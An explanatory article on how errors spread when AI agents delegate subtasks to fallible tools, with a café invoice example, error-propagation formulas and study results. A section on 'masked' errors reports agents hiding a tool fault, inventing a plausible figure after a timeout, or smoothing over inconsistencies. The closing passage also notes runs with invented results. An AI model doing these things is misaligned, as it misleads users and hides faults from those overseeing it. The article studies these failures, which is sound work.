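# How errors spread when AI agents delegate subproblems to fallible tools

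## What happens when an agent hands part of a problem to a tool?

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, taking several steps towards a goal instead of replying once. Many of those steps use tools. A tool is anything outside the model that the agent calls for an answer, such as a calculator, a code executor, a formal solver, a search engine or another model. Tools give agents exact arithmetic, current facts and documents that weren't in the model's training data. They also sometimes return wrong results, which can look exactly like right ones. The damage then depends largely on whether the agent repeats the error, builds on it, catches it or hides it.

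### One call, step by step

Suppose a café owner asks an agent that has a calculator to total an invoice for 24 boxes of coffee at $36.50 a box. The correct total is $876.

The owner's software sends the model the request and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, a description of what it does and the arguments it takes. The model reads all of this as text. To use the calculator, it writes a short structured message containing the tool's name and the expression 24 × 36.50. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code, on the developer's machine or on Anthropic's servers, takes the expression out of the message, runs the calculator and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation again, including the result, and writes either an answer or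 another call. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools or when it hits a limit.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for the company's models. The tool's result usually goes back as a string of text, in whatever format the developer chooses, and the model interprets it "as needed". The calculator's product therefore enters the conversation as a few characters among thousands. The model can't see how the calculator works, so it has to judge the result from the tool's description, the result itself and whatever other information it can use. Each new request to the model includes the earlier messages, so a wrong figure from the second step is still there at the tenth.

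### What counts as a correct result

A calculator is a simple case. It takes an expression and returns a value, which is correct if it equals the true value to the required precision.

A code executor runs a program that the agent has written and returns what the program prints. The output can be correct for that program and still not answer the question. For example, a program that adds the delivery fee twice runs without an error but prints the wrong total.

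A formal solver decides or optimises a problem stated in exact notation. A satisfiability solver determines whether any assignment of true and false values meets a set of logical conditions. A linear-programming solver finds the best value of some quantity under linear constraints, and a proof checker tests whether every step of a proof obeys the rules of a logic. The result is correct if it holds for the problem as written. The solver cannot check whether the notation captures what the café owner wanted.

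Correctness is harder to define for search engines, because they return a set of pages or excerpts instead of a single value. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports web-search tests on 14 models in which each call returned up to five results, each with a title, an address and some text. A reasonable standard is that the excerpts are relevant to the question and true for the date it concerns. For example, a search engine can accurately reproduce last year's price list and still give an agent the wrong current price.

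When the tool is another model, often called a sub-agent, it receives a task in plain language and returns a report. The report is correct if its claims accurately reflect the material behind it, but the calling agent may have little to check them against. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the sub-agent returned one final report, and the caller could not see its intermediate work.

### Three places where an error can enter

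Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave the exchange between model and tool a compact notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| x | the task | find the total for 24 boxes at $36.50 |
| i | the tool input, which the model writes | 24 × 36.50 |
| c | the context: tool descriptions, feedback, earlier steps | the text of the invoice, the calculator's description |
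| t | the tool | the calculator |
| o | the tool result | 876, if all goes well |
| y | the final answer | "The total is $876." |

A star marks the ideal version of a quantity, so o* is the result the agent should have received. Sun and colleagues name three conditions for an accurate result: the input is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool is correct. Each can fail while the other two hold. If the model misreads the quantity and writes 42 × 36.50, a perfect calculator returns 1,533. If the invoice has a second page with a 10 percent discount, and that page never entered the conversation, the calculator returns 876 when the café owes $788.40. If the input and context are fine but the calculator is faulty, it may return 816 instead of 876. The rest of the example follows this last error.

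The agent sees only the number the calculator returns. To correct an error, it has to notice that something is wrong, work out what failed, and choose a fix that matches. Rewriting the expression helps if the input was bad, but if the calculator is faulty, the agent needs a different tool.

Not every deviation deserves a repair. Sun and colleagues write d(o, o*) for the distance between the actual result and the ideal one, and set a threshold ε beyond which the error hurts the task:

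d(o, o*) > ε ⟹ s(y | o) < s(y | o*)

Here s is the score for the task, so the line means that once the result is off by more than ε, the final answer scores lower than it would have with the ideal result. In their example, a household robot's object detector mistakes a tomato for an apple. This ruins a task involving the tomato, but mislabelling a loaf of bread in the background does no harm.

The threshold therefore depends on the task as much as on the tool. If the café owner only wants to know whether the invoice is under $1,000, an answer of $816 is as good as the correct $876. If the owner wants to pay the bill, even a one-cent error is too large. A single number ε is also a simplification, because an error in one direction can matter more than an equal error in the other. Overstating this total by $130 would put it above $1,000 and give the owner the wrong answer, while understating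 it by $130 would not.

The same paper extends the idea to the three sources. The result stays within ε if the input, the context and the tool each stay within a threshold of their own:

d(i, i*) < ε_i and d(c, c*) < ε_c and d(t, t*) < ε_t ⟹ d(o, o*) < ε

Sun and colleagues write in prose that the result is correct "if and only if" the three conditions hold, but their formula includes only the "if". The formula is the safer claim because two mistakes sometimes cancel and leave a correct result.

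### Loud and silent errors

A loud error is a failure with a visible sign, such as an error message or a timeout. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the code that returns the result can set a flag, is_error, to true and add an explanation, for example that a weather service is unavailable or that the call lacked a required location. Anthropic advises developers to suggest in the message what the model could try next, so that it doesn't have to guess.

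Some failures are visible to the software but not to the model. The *Errors* page of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, distinguishes between tool errors, which the model reads and can recover from, and protocol errors, which never reach the model.

A silent error is a wrong result that arrives in the expected form with no sign of failure. The calculator returns 816 instead of 876, and the flag stays unset because nothing has detected a fault. In an experiment reported in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted both loud and silent faults between agents and their tools. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. For the silent fault, the call succeeded and returned a value of the right type with the wrong content: a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, a list with one item missing, or a replaced field. The café's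 faulty total is only 7 percent off, a smaller error than the numerical shifts in that experiment.

Errors from the same source can be loud or silent. Sun and colleagues point out that a badly formed input usually triggers an error message, but a well-formed input with the wrong content usually doesn't. Developers can force a model's calls to match the required format, but a wrong calculation such as 42 × 36.50 would still go through because it is a valid expression. Sun and colleagues also say that faults in the tool itself are mostly silent. The agent then has only indirect cues, such as another tool that disagrees, a result that changes when the agent repeats the call, or a number that is implausibly large or small.

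### Inherited, amplified and masked errors

Once 816 is in the conversation, the agent can pass the error on in several ways.

An agent that passes on a tool's wrong answer unchanged inherits the tool's error. If a calculator totals a café's $876 supplier bill as $816 and the agent reports that figure, the café pays $60 too little and the supplier sends a reminder. The mistake does real harm, but the agent hasn't made it any larger.

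An agent amplifies a tool's error if it makes the error larger or more widespread. Suppose the owner has a monthly budget of $1,000 and has told the agent to spend whatever is left after the coffee on paper filters at $4 a pack. With the correct coffee total, $124 is left, which buys 31 packs. With the faulty total, the agent calculates that $184 is left and orders 46. The agent's own arithmetic is right, but a 7 percent error in the total has become a 48 percent error in the order, and the café goes $60 over budget once the true coffee bill comes in. The error is also harder to correct once the filters are on a delivery van than when it was only a figure in a conversation.

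An agent masks a tool's error when it keeps the error from being seen. In the simplest case, the agent receives 816 from the calculator and reports a different number without mentioning the calculator. If it reports 876, the correct total, the café owner is better off today, but nobody learns that the calculator is faulty, and tomorrow's invoice goes through it again. If it reports 866, which neither the calculator nor correct arithmetic would produce, the owner has a wrong total and no way to trace the cause. An agent can also mask a loud error, by writing down a plausible total after the calculator has timed out. Kraishan saw a milder version in some runs, where agents smoothed over an inconsistency in their report to the user.

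### Own answers and calibration

It matters whether the model could have got the total right alone. Its own answer is the one it gives to the same question without any tool. If that answer would have been $876 and the agent reports the calculator's $816, it has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. If the model couldn't have done the multiplication, relying on the calculator was sensible even though the result was wrong.

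An agent that calls a tool immediately may never work out its own answer, so researchers have to test separately what it would answer without the tool. Yang and colleagues asked each model every question three times without a tool, and counted a question as one the model could answer if at least two of the three replies were correct. On 300 single-operation arithmetic problems, the models' accuracy without tools averaged 85.3 percent.

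An agent that has both its own answer and a tool's result needs some idea of how far to trust each, so calibration matters. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A model is well calibrated at 80 percent confidence if 80 percent of the totals it gives that confidence are correct, and overconfident if only 60 percent are. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets half its totals right and gives each one 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but inaccurate.

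Tools that report a confidence, as object detectors do but ordinary calculators don't, can be well or badly calibrated. Sun and colleagues note that well-calibrated scores make the easier errors recognisable. Errors are harder to recognise when the tool is confidently wrong.

### Why delegation is usually worth it

Tools are still worth using. Some tasks require them. A model can describe sending an email or looking up today's price, but it needs a tool to do either. When a model could attempt a task alone, a working tool often makes its answer much better. The table compares results from experiments by Yang and colleagues, averaged over six models in the first three rows and seven in the last.

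| Task | Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | web search | 53% | 94% |
| Document summaries | sub-agent | 28% | 68% |
| Arithmetic | code executor | 86% | over 99% |
| Questions on long documents | sub-agent | 40% | 99% |

The right-hand column is closer to best-case performance than to everyday performance, because the researchers edited the search results to contain the correct answer and checked the document summaries by hand. In both document tasks, models without a tool had to work from memory, so the gain there comes more from access to the text than from skill at reading it.

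Older models also gained from a calculator. When Sun and colleagues put the correct result in the prompt, five models from 2024 beat their best unaided scores by 8 to 23 percentage points. With a deliberately broken calculator, all five scored below their unaided best.

If an agent accepts every result a tool returns, its accuracy roughly equals the tool's reliability, meaning the probability that the tool's result is correct for that kind of task. Delegation improves accuracy whenever that probability is higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. The model's own accuracy is 40 percent on the long-document questions, so a sub-agent that is right half the time would still do better. On the arithmetic problems it is about 86 percent, which a working calculator easily exceeds but an unreliable one might not. Anthropic advises developers to skip the tool where the model can answer from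 its training, partly because every call adds delay.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but the filter order shows why some do more harm than others. It also assumes that the agent can't correct a tool's mistakes. People put up with imperfect tools because they can correct them, as when a scanner misreads a card number and the customer fixes the digit by hand. Sun and colleagues argue that a model able to correct its tools would widen the thresholds ε_i, ε_c and ε_t, so that a tool could make larger mistakes before they harmed performance on the task.

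## Why do tools return wrong results?

Real arithmetic software usually makes subtler errors than the café's broken calculator did, and some of them come from how it stores numbers.

### Rounding and tolerances

Most numerical code uses a 64-bit format that keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds away the rest. This does little harm until a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The leading digits then cancel, and what remains may be mostly rounding error.

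The exact value of 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ is 1, but a program that evaluates it from left to right in double-precision floating point gets 0, with no warning. At that size the format can represent only every second whole number, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶ before the subtraction. A program that subtracts first gets 1.

Optimisation solvers also accept solutions that break a constraint by less than some small amount, called a tolerance. Suppose a model of a delivery network contains the constraint x ≤ 1,000,000z, where x is the number of boxes leaving a warehouse and z is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. The million is meant to be too large to limit an open warehouse. If the solver treats any z within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole, then z = 0.00001 counts as closed, but the constraint still lets 10 boxes leave. With 1,000 in place of the million, it would let only a hundredth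 of a box leave. *OptArgus* (2026) catalogues the mistakes language models make when they write optimisation problems, including badly chosen constants of this kind and tolerances on the wrong scale.

### The wrong determinants

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors but not programming errors. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013), in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, describe using Mathematica, a program that manipulates formulas and whole numbers exactly, to look for counterexamples to their own conjecture. One of the three found some, but another checked them in a rival system, Maple, and found that they weren't counterexamples. Mathematica then produced "counterexamples" to a theorem that other mathematicians had proved in 1961.

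The trio traced the fault to determinants of matrices with very large integer entries. To reproduce it, they filled a 14 × 14 matrix with random integers between −99 and 99, multiplied the columns by powers of ten from 10¹²³ to 10¹⁴¹², and added a second matrix of small random integers. For one such matrix, two identical calls returned these values:

- first call: about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸
- second call: about −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸
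- Maple and a third system, Sage: about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶²

An update may introduce errors into a tool that was previously reliable. Mathematica returned answers that had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large. Versions 6 and 7 seemed to be free of the error, which appeared in version 8. *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018) reports that it was still there in version 10.

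Sage once had a problem with determinants too, but users had a clue that something was wrong because the program stalled on integer matrices larger than 50 × 50 (*Beyond the black box*, 2016).

### Bugs in formal solvers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks whether any values satisfy a formula, which can include arithmetic and other kinds of data. Researchers test these solvers on large numbers of machine-generated formulas. In *Once4All* (2025), this testing found 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, two widely used solvers. Four were soundness bugs, which make a solver return the wrong verdict. Six more made the solver return an invalid model, a set of values that is supposed to satisfy the formula but doesn't. Three of the Z3 bugs had been in released versions for over six years.

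*Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reported 20 bugs in each of the same two solvers from a newer six-month campaign. In one case, Z3 returned "satisfiable", with an invalid model, for a formula that mixed integer arithmetic with a cosine. These counts don't measure how often the solvers fail in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately generate strange formulas. An agent scheduling deliveries, for example, will rarely write a formula with a cosine in it.

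Proof checkers have also had soundness bugs. Lean, currently the best known, relies on a small core called the kernel to check every proof. A soundness bug in the kernel lets someone prove a false statement, and any other statement can then be proved from it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on certain arguments in a definition. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed only a week before.

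Three days before the Collatz repository appeared, the developers of Lean (2026) released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) recounts that a later version fixed three more, which OpenAI had found by AI testing. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) notes soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

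This probably shouldn't much worry someone whose agent calls Lean in good faith. To trigger the Collatz bug, Kumar's proof had to send the kernel a definition directly, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the mistake. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. It has also become harder to get an invalid proof past Lean. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. de Moura (2026) thinks, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, that any soundness bugs still affecting that kernel are most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime.

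*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug that an honest user was more likely to encounter. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a proof-search command could report success when the kernel had not checked a finished proof.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

A solver with no bugs can still give the café owner a wrong answer. Suppose the owner wants the cheapest order of at least 100 boxes of coffee, and at least a quarter of the boxes must be decaf. Regular coffee costs $36.50 a box and decaf costs $40. The agent writes r and d for the number of boxes of each and gives a linear-programming solver this problem:

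minimise 36.50r + 40d

subject to r + d ≥ 100, d ≥ 0.25r, r ≥ 0, d ≥ 0

The solver returns 80 boxes of regular and 20 of decaf for $3,720, with the status "optimal". That is the best solution to the problem as written, but only a fifth of the order is decaf. The second constraint requires decaf to be at least a quarter of the regular boxes instead of a quarter of all boxes. The constraint should be d ≥ 0.25(r + d), which gives 75 regular and 25 decaf for $3,737.50. Nothing in the solver's output reveals the mistake, and any other correct solver would return the same order.

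Even someone who knew the correct total might miss the faulty constraint. If decaf were the cheaper coffee, both versions of the problem would give the same answer, 100 boxes of decaf, and the error would not show until prices changed.

This kind of mistake takes many forms. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) lists reversed inequalities, missing constraints, costs left out of the total and numbers attached to the wrong product. *OptArgus* also lists preferences turned into strict requirements.

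In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models write programs for 561 optimisation tasks and ran the programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Of 6,171 programs, 4,602 ended with the status "optimal", but 338 of those, or 7.3 percent, had the wrong value. The other 1,569 ended without that status, so the calling software could tell that something had gone wrong. Accuracy ranged from 91.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.1 percent for Qwen 3.6 Plus. It also varied with the type of task, averaging 93.9 percent on problems that split into independent parts but 27.3 percent on five tasks that required adding variables during the solution.

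Other results are much worse. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test on problems that combine several kinds of requirement. In that test, 91.1 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver a problem it could solve, but only 0.5 percent stated the right problem. Li and Hai regard silent failure as the dominant kind in practice. That fits the DeepSeek result but not Li and colleagues' count, where visible failures outnumbered silent ones by more than four to one. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Experts had reviewed all 561 of Li and colleagues' problem statements for clarity, while the requests people give to agents usually aren't reviewed.

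The 7.3 percent is also a minimum, because a wrong formulation can produce the right value by luck, as in the cheap-decaf case. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing formulations directly. They took 18,204 outputs from Qwen2.5, an older model family, each of which was supposed to contain a mathematical description of a problem and code to solve it. An SMT solver then checked whether the two versions allowed the same decisions and ranked them the same way. It proved that they matched in only 43.2 percent of outputs, but much of the shortfall came from missing or unusable code or mathematics. Among the 9,772 pairs that the solver could settle, about one in five described different problems. Matching versions can still be wrong, since the mathematics and the code can both leave out the same requirement.

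Databases have the same weakness. An agent that needs a figure from a database usually writes a query in SQL, the standard database query language, and the database returns whatever the query specifies. Suppose the café owner wants the average number of orders per customer. An inner join, a common way to combine the customer and order tables, drops every customer who has ordered nothing, so the average comes out too high. *DRL* (2026) examined by hand 50 GPT-4o queries that had run without an error but returned something other than the expected result. Of these, 40 contained genuine mistakes, and three of the 50 had this inner-join fault.

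The most common SQL mistake is a wrong filter, the condition that decides which rows to include. Wrong filters account for 129 of the 288 semantic errors in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) and 54.6 percent of the failures in *EntSQL* (2026), where models had to work out company-specific rules from long documents. Error messages don't help models fix these mistakes. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), models that saw their error messages repaired nearly all the failures that weren't timeouts, but they didn't fix queries that ran and requested the wrong data.

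It is harder to say how often this happens. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) puts errors in understanding the question at 5 to 10 percent, depending on the model. But benchmarks also contain mistakes. Based on a human audit, *Certified Against Which Oracle?* estimates that 17.5 percent of 508 questions had a suspect reference query.

### When the problem is a theorem

Similar errors occur when models translate text into logic. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that a model may leave out part of a sentence or make it stronger than the original. In contract law, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models added assumptions with no basis in the text.

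Sometimes the error is in the punctuation, as in a case that *Maestro* (2026) describes from a benchmark of competition problems. The original problem defines a function f and asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational. The formal version has "f 1/2", which Lean parses as f(1)/2. The infinite sum that defines f has no finite value at 1, and Lean assigns the value 0 to such sums, so the formal statement is equivalent to "0 is irrational". Maestro, a system of AI agents that write proofs, disproved this and 21 other benchmark statements. Most of the errors arose during formalisation.

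A working proof checker won't accept a proof of a false statement. Xena, a blog about formal mathematics, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so every attempted proof will fail and someone may investigate why. A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous, because the agent can prove it and report success. Optimisation solvers and databases offer even less protection, since they return a result for almost any well-formed query.

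Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looks at 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. Comparing the Lean statement with the paper's can also be a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

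A formal proof can establish a theorem without verifying the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the argument in its accompanying paper. This mismatch is a reason to distrust the Lean code as a check on that paper's reasoning, but it doesn't make the formal theorem false.

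### Programs, web pages and other models

Programs an agent writes can fail in the same way as its formal problems. Say the café bought 10 boxes at $40 each and 90 at $30 each, and the owner wants the average price per box. A program that averages the two prices prints $35, but the café paid an average of $31 a box.

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested four older open models on 20 code-analysis tasks. The models wrote queries for a program that searches source code. Their final query ran in 98 to 100 percent of trials, but only 30 to 43 percent returned the right result.

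The software that runs the code has bugs too. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to translate part of the standard Python interpreter into Lean, and produced 418 bug reports in the process. Most of the bugs were small, but about 55 could corrupt the interpreter's memory or crash it, though a crash is at least easy to notice.

A web search engine may work correctly and still return a bad source. The page may be out of date, like last year's price list, or its author may have been mistaken. The page may also be accurate but about the wrong thing, such as another supplier with the same name.

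Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, list outdated and incorrect tool data among the reasons a tool-based answer can differ from a model's own. They asked models each question twice, once with only tools and once from only memory. For GPT-4o, only the tool-based answer was correct in 7.2 percent of cases, and only the model's own answer was correct in 2.7 percent. For a small Llama-based model, the figures were 1.2 and 38.1 percent, which suggests it was using its tools badly. The questions were mostly from exams and mathematics benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence of how often search in particular goes wrong.

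A sub-agent can make any of these mistakes and still describe the result confidently. Three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's collection (0.4 percent) have been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. That count includes only errors that somebody has found. A wrong sign is easy to miss in a fluent proof, and an agent that receives only a short summary has even less information to check.

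### Where the fault lies, and whether it repeats

The table sorts these faults by whether they lie in the input, the context or the tool.

| Fault | Where it lies | What the same call gives next time |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding error | tool, though a better formula in the input may avoid it | usually the same wrong number |
| Mathematica's determinants | tool | often a different wrong number |
| Bug in a solver or proof checker | tool | usually the same wrong verdict |
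| Mistranslated problem, or a program for the wrong quantity | input | the same wrong answer |
| Missing company rule or definition | context | the same wrong answer |
| Stale or mistaken web page | tool | the same page, until someone corrects it |
| Page about the wrong thing | input if the query was vague, otherwise tool | usually the same page |
| False claim from a sub-agent | tool | possibly a different report |

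Some of these labels depend on what counts as part of the tool. If the agent writes the coffee problem itself and sends it to a solver, the bad constraint is in the input, where the agent can reread it. If the agent passes the owner's request to a service that writes the constraints, the same mistake happens inside the tool, and the agent may see only the answer, "80 regular, 20 decaf, $3,720".

Calling a tool twice would often have exposed the determinant bug, but it won't help with most of the other errors. A solver given the same wrong constraint, d ≥ 0.25r, will return the same 20 boxes of decaf. Asking the model to write the whole problem again from scratch gives it a chance to get the constraint right, though it may misread "a quarter of the boxes" the same way twice.

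## How does one wrong result affect the steps that follow?

The café's agent turned a coffee total that was 7 percent too low into a filter order that was 48 percent too large. The same error might have done no harm in another task, because its effect depends on how later steps use the number.

### Errors in numbers

The money left in the budget is $1,000 minus the coffee bill. The faulty bill is $60 too low, so the calculated remainder is $60 too high. That error is about 7% of the correct bill, $876, but almost half of the correct remainder, $124.

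The derivative f′(x) gives the size of the new error in dollars. If the input is off by a small amount δ, the output is off by about f′(x)·δ. The derivative of this subtraction is −1, so the error keeps its size and changes direction. The condition number, κ, does the same job for relative errors:

κ = |x · f′(x) / f(x)|

At x = 876, the condition number κ is 876/124, or about 7.1, so the percentage error grows about sevenfold. If the bill were $400, κ would be 400/600, or about 0.67, and the percentage error would shrink. For the 64-bit subtraction that gave 0 instead of 1, κ is about 10¹⁶.

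When one step feeds the next, their condition numbers multiply. Ten steps with κ = 1.5 multiply a small relative error by about 58, while ten steps with κ = 0.5 reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size. These figures hold only for small errors, because the derivative describes a function's behavior only near the correct value.

Rounding can remove an error. If the supplier sold filters only in boxes of 30 packs, the agent could afford one box whether it used the correct total or the faulty one, so the error wouldn't change the order. A threshold can have the same effect, for example if the owner only wanted to know whether the invoice was under $1,000.

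An error is more likely to cause a wrong decision at a threshold when the correct value is close to it. Suppose delivery is free on orders of $850 or more. The faulty total falls short, so the agent budgets for a delivery charge that doesn't exist. A total of $849.99 would lead to the same mistake. The derivative can't predict this effect, since it is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold.

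### Results that are either right or wrong

Errors in many tool results have no meaningful size. A search engine returns the right supplier or the wrong one, and a solver's verdict is true or false. For such results, it makes more sense to ask how likely an error is to carry through the next step into its output.

The software engineers Martin Hiller, Arshad Jhumka and Neeraj Suri called this likelihood error permeability. They defined it as the probability that an error in a given input of a software module leads to an error in a given output. It ranges from 0, when no input errors affect the output, to 1, when all of them do.

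The same idea works for an agent. Suppose each step uses only the result of the step before it, and let e(k) be the probability that the result is wrong after step k. The next result can be wrong in two ways:

- The current result is already wrong, with probability e(k), and the error survives the step, with probability a.
- The current result is right, with probability 1 − e(k), and the step introduces a fresh error, with probability b.

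Adding the two gives

e(k+1) = a·e(k) + b·(1 − e(k))

Here a is the permeability of the step. If the run starts with a correct input, so that e(0) = 0, the solution is

e(k) = e\* · (1 − (a − b)^k), where e\* = b / (1 − a + b)

Over a long run, the error rate settles at e\*. The table shows the percentage of runs that are wrong when each step has a 2 percent chance of a fresh error (b = 0.02).

| Chance that an error survives a step | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
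|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| a = 0.9 | 2.0% | 7.9% | 12.0% | 16.6% |
| a = 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

If each step has a 2 percent chance of introducing an error and nothing ever corrects it, almost a fifth of runs are wrong after ten steps and nearly two thirds after fifty. If each step also has an even chance of correcting an existing error, the share of wrong runs never exceeds about 3.8 percent, however long the runs are.

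When b is small, e\* is roughly b/(1 − a), the rate of new errors times the average number of steps an error lasts. This makes correction especially valuable in long runs. Halving b to 0.01 while a stays at 1 lowers the ten-step error rate from 18.3 to 9.6 percent, but the rate keeps rising, to 39.5 percent after fifty steps. Halving a to 0.5 while b stays at 0.02 keeps the error rate below 4 percent throughout.

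The recursion also covers a run that starts with a wrong tool result, where e(0) = 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.02, the chance that the run is wrong is 50 percent after one step, 14.5 percent after three and about 6 percent after five. With a = 1, the chance stays at 100 percent.

### Where the recursion breaks down

The recursion assumes that a and b are the same at every step, that all errors are equally easy to correct, and that a corrected error never comes back. Agents can violate all three assumptions, which can make the predictions badly wrong.

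The recursion can underestimate how many runs go wrong when errors share a cause. Suppose half of the new errors are slips that the next step always corrects, and the other half come from an outdated price list that every later step also reads, so they are never corrected. The survival probability is 0 for slips and 1 for price errors, which averages 0.5 across new errors. With a = 0.5, the recursion predicts that 3.8 percent of runs will be wrong. Tracking the two kinds separately gives 10.4 percent after ten steps and about 40 percent after fifty, because the price errors accumulate.

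A shared cause can also make the recursion overestimate how many runs go wrong. Suppose one café in fifty has an old price list that makes every step of its run wrong. Each step then has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent and never corrected, 18.3 percent of ten-step runs would end up wrong. Here only 2 percent do, because all the errors fall in the same runs.

Errors also stay in the agent's context, so an agent that has corrected 816 to 876 may still use the old number again later. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a fresh error rises from 2 to 10 percent once a run has contained an error, and that a, the chance that one wrong step is followed by another, is 0.5. Every run will eventually contain an error, and the error rate will settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.5 + 0.1), or 16.7 percent, instead of the 3.8 percent it would reach if the chance of a fresh error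 stayed at 2 percent.

Agents also combine results. If a step needs three earlier results, each with an independent 3.8 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 11 percent. The recursion also leaves out any uncertainty that might be reported along with a step's result.

### One wrong argument in the first call

A researcher can measure how far an error carries by running the same task with and without it. Gurram (2026) did this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* for seven models on tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Each pair of runs used the same model, task and prompt. In one run, software intercepted the model's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, a different patient, or a date shifted by 180 days.

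The tool then correctly answered the altered request. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the fault was in the input, but the agent had written the input correctly. To the agent, the tool had answered a different question. Since the software altered only the first call, the agent could have recovered by noticing the mismatch and calling the tool again.

The tools were simulators, so Gurram could calculate what each call should have returned. An automatic validator checked whether the agent made the right calls with the right arguments, left the calendar or records in the right state, and reported values supported by the correct tool results.

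Across all 1,085 pairs, the wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. In pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call was valid, the rate rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. The table breaks down the difference. The figures for the mixed group are calculated from Gurram's counts.

| Pairs | Number | Wrong without the altered argument | Wrong with it | Difference in points |
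|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls ran cleanly in the altered run | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% | +44.7 |
| No tool ran in either run | 351 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All other pairs | 358 | 33.2% | 53.1% | +19.8 |
| All pairs | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |

The pooled effect is smaller mainly because the fault often had no way to spread. In 351 pairs neither run used a tool, and the validator marks such runs wrong whatever they answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and its error rate barely changed. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose by only 2.9 points because most of its calls were invalid or never ran. Neither result shows that either model resists errors. Error rates for the other five models rose by between 24.6 points (GPT-4.1-mini) and 36.0 points (GPT-3.5-Turbo).

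The software that ran the agents caused part of this. It didn't give the models a list of the arguments each tool accepted, so they often used the wrong names. It also ended the run without making the tool call whenever a model wrote a call and a final answer in the same message. When Gurram gave GPT-4o-mini the accepted arguments, its accuracy on unaltered runs rose from 28.2 to 54.5 percent. A better-designed system would probably have had fewer runs without tool calls, and its pooled effect might have been closer to the 44.7 points.

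Gurram calls the 44.7-point figure descriptive, not causal. Gurram selected the pairs behind it by what happened in the altered run, so they aren't a random sample of tasks or models.

In the clean group, the agents solved 277 tasks without the altered argument but got 186 of those (67 percent) wrong with it. This is a rough estimate of permeability over the whole rest of a run, and it is probably somewhat too high, because some of the 186 results would have changed without any fault. Models' outputs can vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini received different verdicts on about 15 percent of tasks. In the clean group, 18 pairs of runs changed in the opposite direction, from wrong without the altered argument to right with it.

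Across all the pairs, 286 tasks went from right to wrong. In 157 of them, the agent never made the call with the correct argument. In 135 of those, the answer also contained values that the correct result didn't support, so the agent had passed the error on to the user. In the remaining 22, the reported values passed, but the run counted as wrong because the agent hadn't made the correct call. Failures in the other 129 tasks included missing calls, refusals and invented results.

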